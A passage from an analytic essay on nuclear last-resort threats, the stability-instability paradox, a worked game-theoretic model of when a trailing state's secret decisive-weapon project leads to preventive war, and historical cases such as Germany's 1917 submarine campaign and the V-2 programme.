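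*Proceedings*, a 2023 issue of the National Institute for Public Policy's journal, quotes a report that concludes nobody knows whether or how a nuclear war between nuclear-armed states could be kept limited. It also quotes analysts who say the Russian military does not think limited use must lead to uncontrolled escalation. If both are right, that is worrying, because a government may act on a confidence that no evidence supports.

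Keay and Peters (2026), in *From Catastrophic Stability to Optimal Instability*, explored the question by having an AI model, GPT-5.1, play both sides of a war over Taiwan hundreds of times. In their baseline, where the United States seldom used nuclear weapons first, it won 21% of the wars, and 2% ended in catastrophic escalation. When it struck the invasion force with nuclear weapons early on, it won about a quarter of the wars, and 13.7% led to a general nuclear exchange. By these figures, striking first added roughly four wins and nearly twelve catastrophes per hundred wars.

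Keay and Peters draw a different lesson and argue for a larger American arsenal of short- and medium-range nuclear weapons. The simulated United States did better with such an arsenal. Their percentages show how one language model continued a story after reading their theory of escalation. They are useful for finding possibilities that planners have missed, such as answering a desperate nuclear strike with restraint and continued conventional attacks, but they don't estimate what China or the United States would do.

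### Doctrines for a losing war

Several governments have nonetheless planned for nuclear use when they are losing. The best-known plan belonged to the North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO), which expected larger Soviet-led forces to overrun West Germany. Under the strategy of flexible response, adopted in 1967, NATO would fight with conventional weapons first and, if that failed, use nuclear weapons in growing numbers. Many of the shorter-range weapons, however, would have exploded on the territory NATO was defending. Lieber and Press argue that countries with weak conventional forces now rely on nuclear weapons in much the same way as NATO did.

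Pakistan faces a larger Indian army and has never promised not to use nuclear weapons first. It threatens to answer a conventional attack with nuclear weapons, a posture strategists call asymmetric escalation. In 2002 Khalid Kidwai, the general in charge of the arsenal, told two visiting Italian physicists that Pakistan might use nuclear weapons if India conquered a large part of its territory, destroyed a large part of its land or air forces, strangled its economy or destabilised it from within. Pakistan later developed the Nasr, a missile with a range of about 60 kilometres, for use against invading troops. The missile makes early use more believable, but weapons near the front are easier to lose, which adds pressure to use them before they are captured or destroyed.

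Israel has neither confirmed nor denied having nuclear weapons. Its supposed plan to use them if the country faced destruction is known as the Samson option, after the biblical figure who pulled down a temple on his enemies and himself. The journalist Seymour Hersh made the name famous with a 1991 book. Israel has published no nuclear doctrine, so outsiders can't tell how much of a plan exists. Arnan Azaryahu, an aide to an Israeli minister, later said that Defence Minister Moshe Dayan proposed preparing a nuclear demonstration early in the October 1973 war, when Israel was in serious trouble, and that Prime Minister Golda Meir refused.

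A North Korean law of September 2022 allows nuclear use in response to an attack on the leadership or the nuclear forces, including an attack that North Korea judges to be imminent, and to stop a war from expanding or dragging on. If an attack endangers the command system, the law calls for an automatic and immediate nuclear strike. This applies Kahn's logic to a government that fears assassination. How automatic the strike would be in practice is unknown, and a leader who wants to deter an attack on himself would call it automatic whether or not it was.

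Russia's 2020 doctrine allowed a nuclear response to a conventional attack that threatened "the very existence of the state." In November 2024 President Vladimir Putin approved a looser version, which refers to a critical threat to the sovereignty or territorial integrity of Russia or its ally Belarus. Taken literally, this could cover much smaller defeats, especially as Russia claims parts of Ukraine as its own. But by then Ukrainian troops had held part of Russia's Kursk region for more than three months, and Russia kept fighting them with conventional weapons. A government can gain by publishing a threshold lower than the point at which it would really act, because the published threshold serves as a threat.

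### Ukraine in the autumn of 2022

The most closely documented recent test of a last-resort threat came before that revision. In September 2022, Ukrainian forces broke through Russian lines in the Kharkiv region and also pressed towards the southern city of Kherson. According to Bob Woodward's book *War*, as reported in ABC News' *US scrambled to urge Putin not to use nuclear weapons in Ukraine*, American intelligence estimated a 50% chance that Putin would use tactical nuclear weapons (those meant for use on or near a battlefield) if Ukraine surrounded 30,000 Russian troops in Kherson. The estimate had previously been 5% or 10%, according to a summary of the same report.

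Sanger describes a different trigger in *Biden's Armageddon Moment*. He writes that the CIA warned the chance of nuclear use might reach 50% or more if Ukraine destroyed Russia's defensive lines and seemed about to retake Crimea. He also reports that there was no evidence of Russia moving nuclear weapons. On 1 October, senior American officials still called the chance low, according to a New York Times report quoted in Political Wire's *Putin's Nuclear Threats Stir Growing Alarm* (2022).

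These accounts are easier to reconcile if the 50% applied only to a Russian collapse. Suppose officials saw a 20% chance of such a collapse, and a 5% chance of nuclear use without one. The overall chance would then be 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 14%. Few people would call a 14% chance of nuclear war low, but it is far below 50%. President Joe Biden spoke of "Armageddon" at a fundraising event on 6 October, and AP's *Biden's 'Armageddon' talk edges beyond bounds of US intel* (2022) treated the remark as going further than the intelligence did.

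Russia withdrew from Kherson in November, which saved its troops and averted the collapse. The 50% estimate was conditional on that collapse, so nobody can say whether it was too high or too low. According to a later account of the crisis, William Burns, then the CIA's director, said in 2024 that there had been "a genuine risk" of nuclear use. His statement is good evidence of what the American government believed, but weaker evidence of what Putin intended.

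It is also unclear how far the threat worked. American officials warned Moscow against using nuclear weapons, and fear of escalation affected which weapons the United States would supply. But Ukraine kept advancing, and Russia retreated from Kherson, a city it had claimed to annex weeks earlier. The episode fits Powell's point, from his work on crisis stability, that a frightened or losing side may take a way out if it has one. Losing Kherson did not endanger the Russian state, so the retreat is weak evidence of what a nuclear power would do if its survival were at stake and it had nowhere to retreat to.

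### Safer from conquest, freer to fight

A last-resort threat can prevent a war of conquest without preventing smaller wars. If both sides believe that neither will let a conflict go nuclear, they may feel free to fight below the nuclear level. Strategists call this the stability-instability paradox, which *India and Pakistan's Unstable Peace* (Kapur, 2005) traces to a 1965 essay by Glenn Snyder.

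Powell's version sounds almost like the opposite. He finds that a less stable nuclear balance, in which force raises the risk more steeply, makes intense conflict less likely and low-level conflict more likely. Both versions fit the table, which shows that a last-resort threat can limit the size of a war well before it prevents one. When the nuclear risks are low, the leading side launches the large offensive. Doubling those risks reduces the war to a border operation, and only a much greater increase prevents it.

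Some Cold War strategists accepted the implication and wanted conventional war in Europe to carry a nuclear risk. Trager (2024), in *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict*, notes that they avoided the word "destabilize" and talked about "coupling" conventional and nuclear war. But coupling makes any small war that still breaks out more dangerous.

The weaker side can exploit this danger too. In 1999, a year after India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons, Pakistani troops crossed the line dividing Kashmir and seized heights near Kargil. India fought to expel them but kept its forces on its own side. India's official inquiry concluded that Pakistan had exploited the room for conflict below the nuclear threshold. Whether the tests caused the war is harder to say, since the two countries had already fought over Kashmir without nuclear weapons. Trager cites a 2008 debate between Kapur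 and Sumit Ganguly over whether the tests prompted such conflicts or the conflicts happened despite them.

India has since looked for ways to use its greater strength in the same space. *Threading the Needle* (2025) argues that a state can coerce a nuclear-armed rival if it has a limited conventional option that can succeed without crossing the thresholds it wants to respect. India struck targets that it linked to militants in 2016 and 2019, and in May 2025 the two countries exchanged air and missile strikes for four days. Park, in *Nuclear Opportunism*, describes nuclear weapons as a "strategic ceiling" under which states can fight intensely without expecting total war. The ceiling's reliability depends on both sides' guesses about where it is. Kapur points out that leaders act on how likely they think escalation is, and that this perception can change.

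*How to Think About Nuclear Crises* notes that studies have found nuclear weapons to have no effect, a limited effect or a substantial effect on how crises end, and suggests that the findings differ because crises differ in kind. The South Asian record is more encouraging than the theory might suggest. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) finds that Indian and Pakistani leaders have been fairly good at containing escalation in the six crises since 1999, although they have not become less willing to take risks.

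Six crises are too few to show the practice is safe. If each had carried a 3% risk of nuclear war, the chance of avoiding it in all six would still have been 83%. Schelling made the same point about Russian roulette, where surviving one turn is no reason to think the next will be less dangerous.

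## When the capability makes war less likely and when more likely

A trailing side that can gamble on the capability may use that possibility to bargain for better terms, or it may accept a settlement and then build in secret. The two sides can stay at peace if some share of the prize is large enough to deter the trailing side from building in secret and small enough for the leading side to concede. An extension of the running example shows when such a share exists. Its numbers are invented, so whether each factor makes war more or less likely matters more than the exact thresholds.

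### A settlement worth breaking

Without the capability, war is worth 0.1 to the trailing side and 0.7 to the leading side. Any settlement that gives the trailing side a share between 0.1 and 0.3 is better for both sides than war. This interval is Fearon's bargaining range.

Now suppose the trailing side can gamble on the capability, which lowers its payoff by 0.1 and has a 35% chance of working. If the leading side fights an ordinary war and the trailing side gambles during it, the leading side gets only 0.55. The leading side can instead attack early, which lowers its own payoff by an extra 0.1, ends the project and cuts the trailing side's chance of winning from 0.2 to 0.1. War is then worth 0.9 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.7 to the leading side and 0.1 − 0.1 = 0 to the trailing side.

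The leading side will therefore still concede up to 0.3, and the trailing side has reason to accept even less than before. If nothing else happened, a settlement would be easier to reach with the capability than without it. The trouble comes after the settlement:

1. The leading side either attacks or offers the trailing side a share x.
2. If the trailing side accepts, it either keeps the deal or pays k to build in secret.
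3. The leading side detects a secret project with probability v, the visibility, and attacks. The trailing side is left with nothing and has still paid k.
4. An undetected project works with probability q, and its owner takes the whole prize without a fight. If it fails, nobody finds out and the trailing side keeps x.

Keeping the deal is worth x, and breaking it is worth (1 − v)[q + (1 − q)x] − k. The trailing side keeps the deal if

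x ≥ [(1 − v)q − k] / [1 − (1 − v)(1 − q)].

At 50% visibility the right-hand side is 0.075 ÷ 0.675, or 0.11. Any share between 0.11 and 0.3 keeps the peace.

At 20% visibility it is 0.18 ÷ 0.48, or 0.375, which is more than the leading side will concede. If the leading side offers nothing and hopes that it finds the project or that the project fails, it can expect 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.65 = 0.66. Attacking at once is worth 0.7, so it attacks. The trailing side, which has not built anything yet, gets nothing and would have been better off if the capability had never been possible.

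The boundary lies at a visibility of about 27%. More generally, peace requires

v ≥ 1 − (0.3 + k) / (0.3 + 0.7q).

Even a weapon that is certain to work needs only 60% visibility. The simplified game based on Debs and Monteiro's theory needed 75%, partly because the leading side in that game could not improve its offer.

A trailing side gains from being somewhat hard to monitor. At 50% visibility, the leading side can keep it from gambling on the capability by conceding 0.11, and at 30% it has to concede 0.27. But if the trailing side cuts visibility to 20%, the leading side will attack. Since neither government knows the exact level of visibility, a side that hides its laboratories to get better terms could easily provoke an attack.

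### Changing one number at a time

Suppose visibility stays at 20% but the project costs 0.2 instead of 0.1. The share needed to deter the trailing side from pursuing the project falls from 0.375 to 0.17, and peace is possible again, as it is whenever the project costs more than about 0.14. Export controls that make key parts more expensive may therefore partly substitute for better intelligence.

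The project's cost helps keep the peace mainly before the project starts, because money already spent no longer discourages anyone. If the project is half paid for and its chance of working has risen to 50%, the visibility that peace requires rises from 27% to 46%. This is consistent with Bas and Coe's finding that late deals have to be more generous than early ones.

A weapon is more dangerous when it seems more likely to work. At 50% visibility, peace holds only while q, the chance that the weapon works, is below about 0.71. Raising q from 0.35 to 0.8 raises the necessary share to 0.33, and peace fails. The trailing side decides whether to gamble based on its own estimate of q, so engineers who convince their government that the chance is 80% can bring on a war over a weapon that would probably have failed, provided the leading side knows what they have been promising.

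How much the weapon would win also matters. If it would bring the trailing side 0.8 of the prize instead of all, a share of 0.26 is enough even at 20% visibility. Coe and Vaynman similarly argue that limiting a technically capable state to a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than limiting it to zero, because cheating on the higher limit changes the balance of power less.

### How long the project takes

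A slower build gives the leading side more time to detect it. If that side has a 10% chance of detecting the project in each period, its cumulative chance is 10% after one period, 19% after two and 27.1% after three. The project leads to war if it takes two periods, but three is just long enough to avoid war.

The calculation assumes that each period brings a new chance of detection. But if the project is in a tunnel that no satellite passes over and no informant knows about, ten years of looking may be no more likely to find it than one. Suppose there is only a 25% chance that the leading side is watching the right places at all. Its total chance of detection then cannot exceed 25%, so it can never reach 27%, however slow the project is.

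Slow projects are also less alarming in any one period. In most models of preventive war the shift in power is certain to come, but Bas and Coe (2012), in *Arms Diffusion and War*, let it arrive by chance. They find that even a very large shift does not cause war if it is unlikely to happen soon. Take the running odds and suppose that success would cut the leading side's chance of winning from 0.8 to 0.1. Suppose also that war costs each side 0.1 in every later period, and that each period counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. If λ is the chance that the project succeeds in the coming period, their condition for an attack is

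0.8 − 0.1 + 9λ × 0.7 > 1 + 9λ × 0.2,

where 9 is 0.9 ÷ (1 − 0.9). The leading side attacks if λ is above about 7%.

If a leading side plans to attack later but unexpectedly succeeds early, outside observers cannot tell it apart from one that never planned to attack.

A rival can also learn from a lack of news. In the proofs for their model of a watched nuclear programme, Bas and Coe work out what a rival should believe after several periods without news of the programme's stage. Suppose an early programme has a 10% chance of reaching its advanced stage in each period, and an advanced one has a 20% chance of producing a weapon. After one period without news, the chance that the programme is advanced is 8%. After three it is 19%, and after ten it is 36%. It never exceeds 44%, because a programme that had been advanced for a long time would probably have produced its weapon, and everyone would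 know. But if an early programme is at least as likely to advance in each period as an advanced one is to produce a weapon, the estimate approaches 100%.

A long development period makes war less likely if the rival gets some news about the programme while it is under way. Without any news, the rival's suspicion can grow until it attacks a programme that has made no progress.

The leading side may feel threatened even if it is working on the same weapon, because it has less to gain from the weapon than its rival does. Suppose each side has a 5% chance of getting the weapon in the next period. If only the leading side gets it, its chance of winning rises from 0.8 to 0.95. If only the trailing side does, the leading side's chance falls to 0.1, and if both do, it stays at 0.8. The leading side's chance of winning therefore falls by an average of 2.6 percentage points. Bas and Coe (2012) find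 that war can break out before either side has the weapon, and that it is more likely when the expected shift is lopsided or when the sides expect a war as soon as one of them succeeds.

### Would the leading side really attack?

Peace at 50% visibility depends on the leading side's threat to attack any project it finds. It would carry out that threat, because attacking is worth 0.7 once it has found a project, while leaving the project alone is worth (1 − q)(1 − x), which is at most 0.65.

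The threat is weaker when the project is unlikely to succeed. If q is 0.2 and the trailing side holds a share of 0.1, leaving the project alone is worth 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 to the leading side, which does nothing. The trailing side can then build in the open, so there is no arms-race stability even though there is no war.

Peace is harder to keep when the extra cost of the early attack is either too low or too high. If it were zero, attacking would be worth 0.8 to the leading side, which would then concede only 0.2, and peace would require a visibility of 38%. If it were 0.2, the leading side would concede up to 0.4, enough to keep the trailing side from gambling on the capability even at 20% visibility. If it were 0.3, attacking would be worth 0.5 to the leading side. A trailing side with a share of 0.11 could then ignore the threat, because the leading side would get 0.58 by leaving it alone.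 Better strike forces therefore help peace by making the threat more believable, but hurt it by making the leading side concede less.

The example also assumes that an attack ends the project for good. If what survived were worth 0.1 to the trailing side, the share needed at 50% visibility would rise from 0.11 to 0.19. Iraq's and Iran's programmes suggest that partial survival is more realistic.

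### False alarms

In the analysis so far, as in Coe and Vaynman's model, the leading side sometimes misses a project but never mistakenly believes one exists. Real intelligence agencies make both mistakes, and false alarms cause more trouble than one might expect.

Suppose the leading side's threat to attack works perfectly and the trailing side never builds the capability. Then every alarm is false, and because the leading side knows this, it has no reason to attack when one sounds. But if it won't attack, the trailing side has no reason to refrain from building.

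As in the simplified game of hidden building, the only stable outcome is for both sides to be unpredictable. With a share of 0.2, a 50% chance of detecting a real project and a 10% chance of a false alarm, the trailing side builds 10% of the time. After an alarm, there is a 36% chance that a project exists, which makes attacking and waiting equally good for the leading side. The leading side attacks after 82% of alarms, which makes building and not building equally good for the trailing side.

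War breaks out about 11% of the time, and nearly two-thirds of the attacks hit a side that has built nothing. Without false alarms, the same share at the same visibility would have prevented war.

If the false-alarm rate falls from 10% to 1%, the chance of war falls to about 1%, even though the leading side is no better at finding real projects. Governments that want to prevent such a war might do well to spend less on new ways to detect suspicious activity and more on checking what they have already found, for instance by agreeing in advance that an inspector can visit a suspect site within days.

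### What the inspectors learn

Inspections can raise visibility, but they may also help the leading side plan an attack. Coe and Vaynman prove that without this side effect, some level of imperfect monitoring would always be enough to support a deal, even if the arming side could quickly get a decisive weapon and its rival could respond only slowly.

Because of the side effect, a little inspection can do more harm than good. Suppose inspectors raise visibility from 20% to 30%. The share needed to keep the trailing side honest falls from 0.375 to 0.27, slightly less than the most the leading side would concede. But if the inspectors also learn enough about air defences to raise the value of attacking from 0.7 to 0.75, the leading side will concede only 0.25, and the deal fails.

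If the same leak came with 50% visibility, the deal would survive because 0.11 would be enough. It would fail again if wider access raised the value of attacking above about 0.89.

How much inspectors need to see depends partly on what the deal bans. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing nuclear material with a ban on turning it into weapons. The material comes from reactors and enrichment plants, which are few, large and slow. Making the weapon takes little space, could happen at many military bases and looks much like testing ordinary explosives, so inspectors would have to see far more. For a late-stage capability, the best step to ban is probably the biggest and slowest one, even if a later step is closer to the finished capability.

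New monitoring technology, such as small satellites and AI, does not always make a deal easier, as *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) points out.

### A project out of reach

Now suppose the project is so deep underground that no attack can stop it. The trailing side would keep building during a war, so war is worth 0.55 to the leading side. If the leading side instead concedes 0.1 and lets the project run, it gets 0.65 × 0.9 = 0.585, so it prefers to wait, however visible the project is.

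In this example, protection removes the preventive war but lets the project go ahead, which leaves the leading side with a 35% chance of losing everything without a shot being fired.

The danger can return when the weapon is finished, if using it means bringing it out of the tunnel. Powell works out when an advantage from striking first leaves no division of the prize that both sides prefer to attacking. Suppose attacking first raises a side's chance of winning by f, being attacked lowers it by f, and war destroys a fraction d of the prize. No such division exists if

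2f(1 − d) > d.

If war destroys a fifth of the prize, an f above 0.125 is enough. Powell treats this as another commitment problem, because a side that keeps talking gives its rival the chance to strike first.

### A war that the capability prevents

Without the capability, the two sides in the example always settle, so adding it can only leave the risk of war at zero or raise it. To test whether the capability can ever prevent a war, the example has to start with some risk of one.

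When a side has private information about its own strength, its rival faces what Powell calls a risk-return trade-off in deciding how much to offer. A larger offer is more likely to be accepted but leaves less for the side that makes it.

Suppose the leading side believes there is a 55% chance that the trailing side's army would win a war with probability 0.2, as before, and a 45% chance that it is stronger and would win with probability 0.4. The trailing side would accept 0.1 if its army is weaker but would insist on 0.3 if its army is stronger. Offering 0.3 guarantees peace and leaves the leading side with 0.7. Offering 0.1 leaves it with 0.9 if the trailing side accepts and 0.5 if they fight, so the expected value is 0.55 × 0.9 + 0.45 × 0.5 = 0.72. The leading side therefore offers 0.1 and accepts a 45% risk of war.

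Suppose the trailing side can now develop a late capability that an attack can't reach, and would do so only if war came. If its army is the weaker type, it would gamble on the capability, which raises the value of war to it from 0.1 to 0.15. If its army is the stronger type, it would not gamble, because it does better by fighting on as before. The leading side's low offer therefore has to rise to 0.15, and making that offer is worth 0.55 × 0.85 + 0.45 × 0.5 = 0.69 to the leading side. Offering 0.3 leaves it with 0.7, so it now prefers the higher offer, and the risk of war disappears.

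The capability prevents the war by raising the smallest offer a weak opponent will accept, so the leading side gains less from using a low offer to test whether its opponent is weak. The effect is fragile, and with these numbers it appears only if the chance of a strong army is between 43% and 50%. Below 43% the leading side still makes the low offer, and above 50% it would have made a generous offer even without the capability.

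A last-resort threat prevents war more reliably. If war would do a further 0.5 in expected damage to the leading side, that side would make the generous offer whenever it put the chance of a strong army above 22%. A weapon that makes victory painful therefore seems better for preventing war than one that might reverse the result, provided the other side believes the threat.

### When failure hurts

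Some projects do harm when they fail, for example by releasing a disease or poisoning a region. In the main example at 20% visibility, peace returns if failure would harm the trailing side by 0.07 or more. If the harm is 0.1, the share that keeps that side honest falls from 0.375 to 0.27.

Harm to the leading side doesn't deter the trailing side from building, because the trailing side doesn't count it. It only makes the leading side less willing to leave the project alone. A dangerous project therefore deters its owner to the extent that the owner expects to share the damage and believes that failure is possible. A government that has persuaded itself the weapon can't fail will ignore both the danger and the poor odds of success.

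### Leaders with different sums to do

The trailing side's leader may not pay for the project himself. If he ignores its cost, peace requires a visibility of 45% instead of 27%.

The trailing side's leader is more likely to gamble if the settlement would lose him his job. Suppose his supporters will remove him for accepting anything less than 0.4, and the leading side will concede 0.3 at most. Keeping the deal is then worth nothing to him personally, so any chance of success is better than none. He gambles unless detection is certain or an attack threatens him with something worse than losing office. Goemans and Fey describe the general problem as a premium that the other side would have to concede to avoid war, and here the premium is larger than the losses from war.

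The leaders of the side that is ahead may also gain personally from attacking. If that gain is 0.05, perhaps through votes, they will concede only 0.25, and the visibility required for peace rises to 32%. An unpopular government that is ahead can therefore be a danger even if the government that is behind has every reason to keep its word.

### A peace the trailing side can live with

A settlement also has to last. The trailing side gives up its chance of the weapon now and depends on the leading side to honour the deal later. If the trailing side thinks its share is safe with probability r, a promised share of 0.3 is worth only 0.3r to it. The deal then holds if r is at least 37% at 50% visibility, or at least 89% at 30% visibility.

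Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider how a state that may soon be overwhelmingly strong could make such a promise believable. They discuss the United States with powerful AI, but the two difficulties they identify apply more generally. First, a penalty that would hurt the state today may be trivial once it is much stronger. Second, today's leaders may be sincere but unable to guarantee how their successors will act, or even how they themselves will act once they have more power. Patell and Guest also note that reassurance can be partial, as long as it is enough to keep the rival from acting. It need not last forever if the rival expects its position to improve. In the example, if the trailing side is easy to watch, even a promise it thinks will probably be broken can be enough to keep it from cheating.

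The leading side can also make peace more valuable without conceding more of the prize. If trade is worth 0.1 to the trailing side and would stop if that side broke the deal, then keeping the deal with a 0.3 share of the prize is worth 0.4 to it. That is above the 0.375 needed at 20% visibility, so the two sides can stay at peace where they would otherwise have fought.

What the leading side concedes matters as well as how much. Suppose the share it concedes includes the mine or test range that the project needs, and so raises the project's chance of working from 35% to 50%. At 30% visibility, the share needed to keep the trailing side from cheating then rises from 0.27 to 0.38, and the concession leads to war. Powell examines bargaining over territory that is itself a source of military power. If conceding the territory shifts power gradually, the sides can usually avoid war by making a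 series of small concessions. A sudden shift, such as from the loss of a mountain pass, leads to war if it changes the odds by more than about d / (1 − d), where d is the fraction of the prize that war destroys. If war destroys a fifth of the prize, that threshold is 0.25.

### Conditions and their effects

The thresholds below come from the example, with the other numbers unchanged unless the row gives them.

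| Condition | Effect on the danger of war | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Project easier to detect | Lower | Peace is possible above 27% visibility |
| Project more expensive | Lower | At 20% visibility, a cost above 0.14 restores peace |
| Weapon more likely to work | Higher | At 50% visibility, peace fails above a 71% chance |
| Slower build | Lower if the watcher gets news, otherwise uncertain | With a 10% chance of detection per period, three periods are enough |
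| Early attack costs the attacker less | Higher | With no extra cost, peace requires 38% visibility |
| False alarms | Higher | A 10% rate brings war about 11% of the time |
| Inspections | Lower if they reveal little else | At 30% visibility, a leak worth 0.05 to the attacker ruins the deal |
| Unfinished project out of reach | Lower, but the project goes ahead | The leading side waits at any visibility |
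| Finished weapon exposed to attack | Higher | No stable division if striking first adds more than 0.125 to the chance of winning |
| Trailing army's strength unknown, project out of reach | Sometimes lower | A 45% risk of war disappears |
| Failure harms the builder | Lower | At 20% visibility, harm of 0.07 restores peace |
| Trailing leader ignores the cost | Higher | Peace requires 45% visibility |
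| Trailing leader can't survive the settlement | Much higher | Only certain detection or a worse personal fate stops the gamble |
| Peace brings the trailing side other benefits | Lower | Trade worth 0.1 restores peace at 20% visibility |
| Concession helps the project | Higher | At 30% visibility, raising the chance of success to 50% ruins the deal |

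## Late weapons in real wars

Real governments have to rely on forecasts, unlike the governments in the worked example, which know the odds. Germany made an unusually precise forecast in the First World War, when it expected to lose and staked the outcome on its submarines.

### The submarine campaign of 1917

*Germany Unleashes the U-Boats* (Gay, 2026) describes how Germany faced slow exhaustion at the end of 1916. Its armies were holding, but its enemies had more people and wealth, and a British blockade restricted its supplies of food and fuel. Erich Ludendorff, the general who largely ran the German war effort, later wrote that defeat had seemed inevitable if the war dragged on. British leaders were confident of winning eventually.

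German submarines were already attacking merchant ships, but under restrictions meant to keep the United States neutral. In an unrestricted campaign, they would sink any ship near Britain without warning, including neutral ones. Unlike a late capability, the submarines already existed, so the navy needed only three weeks to prepare. The campaign otherwise had much in common with a late capability, since its supporters expected it to decide the war, but it might fail and would probably bring the United States in against Germany.

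Holtzendorff (1916), the admiral who headed the naval staff, set out the forecast in a memorandum to the army's commander. He estimated that about 10.75 million tons of shipping supplied Britain. He expected submarines to sink 600,000 tons a month, or 3 million in five months, and fear to keep away another 1.2 million tons of neutral shipping. Together these losses came to 39% of the total, which he thought would force Britain to ask for peace before August 1917. A restricted campaign would cut the total by only about 18%, which he thought too little. He wanted to avoid war with the United States, but would not give up the campaign to do so. He expected a shortage of ships to keep most American troops at home.

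The chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, asked where Germany would stand if the admirals were wrong. Goemans and Fey recount that the navy replied by asking where he thought Germany would stand by autumn if it had not used the submarines. This reply was an argument about w, the chance of winning without the gamble. Bethmann Hollweg had to rely on the navy's figures for q, the chance that the gamble would succeed. Herwig finds in *Total Rhetoric, Limited War* that even the campaign's fiercest opponents based their arguments on those figures.

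The British cabinet heard on 28 December 1916 that an unrestricted submarine campaign would probably begin in the spring. It offered no terms that might have persuaded Germany to hold back. The campaign began on 1 February 1917. The table gives the tonnage that submarines sank, in thousands of tons, using figures from Abbatiello's *Atlantic U-boat Campaign* (2016).

| Month in 1917 | German count | British count |
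|---|---|---|
| February | 520 | 497 |
| March | 564 | 553 |
| April | 860 | 868 |
| May | 616 | 590 |
| June | 697 | 674 |
| July | 556 | 545 |
| August | 472 | 509 |

By either count, the submarines sank more than the 3 million tons Holtzendorff had promised for the first five months, but Britain did not ask for peace.

He wrongly assumed that losing ships would make Britain lose the war. Herwig points out that four ships could carry the 15,000 tons of grain Britain needed each day, so the government gave grain priority over other cargo. Farmers ploughed up grassland, and bakers mixed other flours with wheat. Timber went to coal mines instead of houses. Britain also had American credit, and its neutral neighbours kept trading with it, partly because Germany had to let them.

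Merchant ships began crossing the Atlantic in convoys in the spring, though the system was not fully working until the summer. A few large groups of ships were harder for a submarine to find than hundreds of ships sailing alone, and their escorts made attacks dangerous. Herwig counts 393 losses among 95,000 ships that crossed in convoy, or 0.4%. Chemins de mémoire's *1917*, a French government history page, puts losses at 0.2% in convoy and 7% for ships without an escort.

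Convoys came too late to be the main reason the five-month forecast failed. They probably explain why losses never returned to April's level, which may have mattered a great deal. In April, Admiral John Jellicoe, the head of the British navy, told a visiting American admiral that the Germans would win unless Britain could stop the losses soon. The campaign was perhaps a bad bet, but it had some chance of success.

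This kind of failure is easy to miss in the gamble inequality because q combines the chance that the weapon performs as promised with the chance that this performance wins the war. Suppose the navy had a 90% chance of sinking the promised tonnage, and doing so had a 20% chance of defeating Britain. Then q was 0.18, less than the 0.2 that the trailing side in the example has without gambling. Holtzendorff's staff had good evidence for the first chance but estimated the second partly from guesses about national character, such as the claim that the British lacked the discipline for rationing.

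German leaders may also have underestimated w. The Russian tsar fell six weeks after the campaign began, and part of the French army mutinied that spring. If Germany had waited, it might have faced weakened enemies and no American army. Holtzendorff was right that American soldiers would be slow to come, as only 225,000 had landed in France by the end of 1917. By the following summer they were arriving at 10,000 a day. Nearly half of the soldiers the US Navy escorted crossed in eighteen German liners that the United States had seized in its ports. Holtzendorff had counted on the crews to disable most of the German ships there.

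More submarines would have improved the odds, but Germany would have had to order them years earlier. An internal navy study in 1914 had estimated that at least 222 were needed. Germany had 111 when the campaign started. Allowing for repairs and travel, that left about 32 on patrol around Britain and in the Atlantic at any time. None of the submarines ordered from May 1916 onwards entered service before the war ended.

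### The V-2

The V-2, the first ballistic missile, took many years to develop, unlike the submarine campaign. According to Neufeld, in *Hitler, the V-2, and the Battle for Priority, 1939-1943*, the German army began studying liquid-fuelled rockets in the early 1930s and in 1936 settled on the main features of a missile that would carry a one-tonne warhead about 270 kilometres. Germany was not yet at war. The army's artillery officers wanted a weapon that could outrange any gun, and they believed on thin evidence that other countries were developing missiles too.

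Defeat had more influence on the decision to mass-produce the V-2 missile. Adolf Hitler had cut the project's steel supply in November 1939, after the quick victory over Poland. He approved production in December 1942, a month after Soviet forces encircled a German army at Stalingrad, and in July 1943 he called the missile a weapon that could decide the war. Neufeld links this interest to Germany's worsening position and to British bombing of German cities. But Hitler had already told the missile's developers in August 1941, when his armies were advancing deep into the Soviet Union, that it would revolutionise warfare.

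The timetable was as optimistic as the ones Wohlstetter described. In September 1939 the army's commander demanded that the missile be ready by September 1941, two years ahead of the existing plan. The first attacks on London and Paris came in September 1944. Neufeld thinks that disputes over priority delayed the project by only a few months and that most of the delay came from difficult engineering. The project's leaders had accepted impossible deadlines partly to keep support for the project.

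Germany spent about two billion marks on the V-2 missile and launched about 3,000, or nearly 700,000 marks per missile launched. In the National WWII Museum's *Wernher von Braun and the Nazi Rocket Program* (2019), Neufeld says that the V-2 killed about 5,000 people, fewer than two per launch. At least 10,000 concentration camp prisoners died because of the programme, many of them in the underground factory that assembled the missile.

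The V-1, a small pilotless aircraft, was cheaper than the V-2 and did more harm in Britain. It took about 800 hours of labour to build, while the thousandth V-2 took an estimated 7,500. According to the US Strategic Bombing Survey's *Aircraft Division Industry Report* (1947), the V-1 killed or injured some 60,000 people and the V-2 just under 25,000. The V-2's advantage was that nothing could stop it once it was in the air.

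Aircraft were the obvious alternative. The military history site Weapons and Warfare cites a Bombing Survey estimate that producing both weapons in 1944–45 used resources equivalent to 24,000 fighters, when Germany was building about 36,000 aircraft a year. The real sacrifice was probably smaller, because Germany was short of fuel and trained pilots by then, and many of those fighters might never have flown.

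Allied governments knew a good deal about the project. British bombers hit the research centre at Peenemünde in August 1943, which may have delayed the missile by about two months, and production then moved underground. The Bombing Survey found that Allied estimates of V-weapon output were within 10% of the German figures. But Allied intelligence missed a factory at Jenbach in Austria, the only source of the missile's fuel pumps, where an attack would have hurt the project most. In the worked example, by contrast, a leading side that detects a project can destroy it.

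The Bombing Survey suggests that London's story might have been considerably different if the attacks had begun a year earlier with ten times as many missiles. At the same number of deaths per missile, they would have killed about 27,000 people in the London area. German bombing had killed more than 40,000 British civilians in 1940 and 1941, and Britain had not made peace. Neufeld argues that the V-2 came too early, because a ballistic missile needed a nuclear warhead and much better guidance to be worth its cost. So even if the V-2 had been ready sooner, it would have had almost no chance of winning the war.

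### Gambling with the army

A losing side can also gamble with the forces it already has. One of Goemans and Fey's examples of a risky strategy is stripping one part of the front to attack at another. This requires no long building period during which the leading side could interfere, but any troops the attacker loses can't defend it later.

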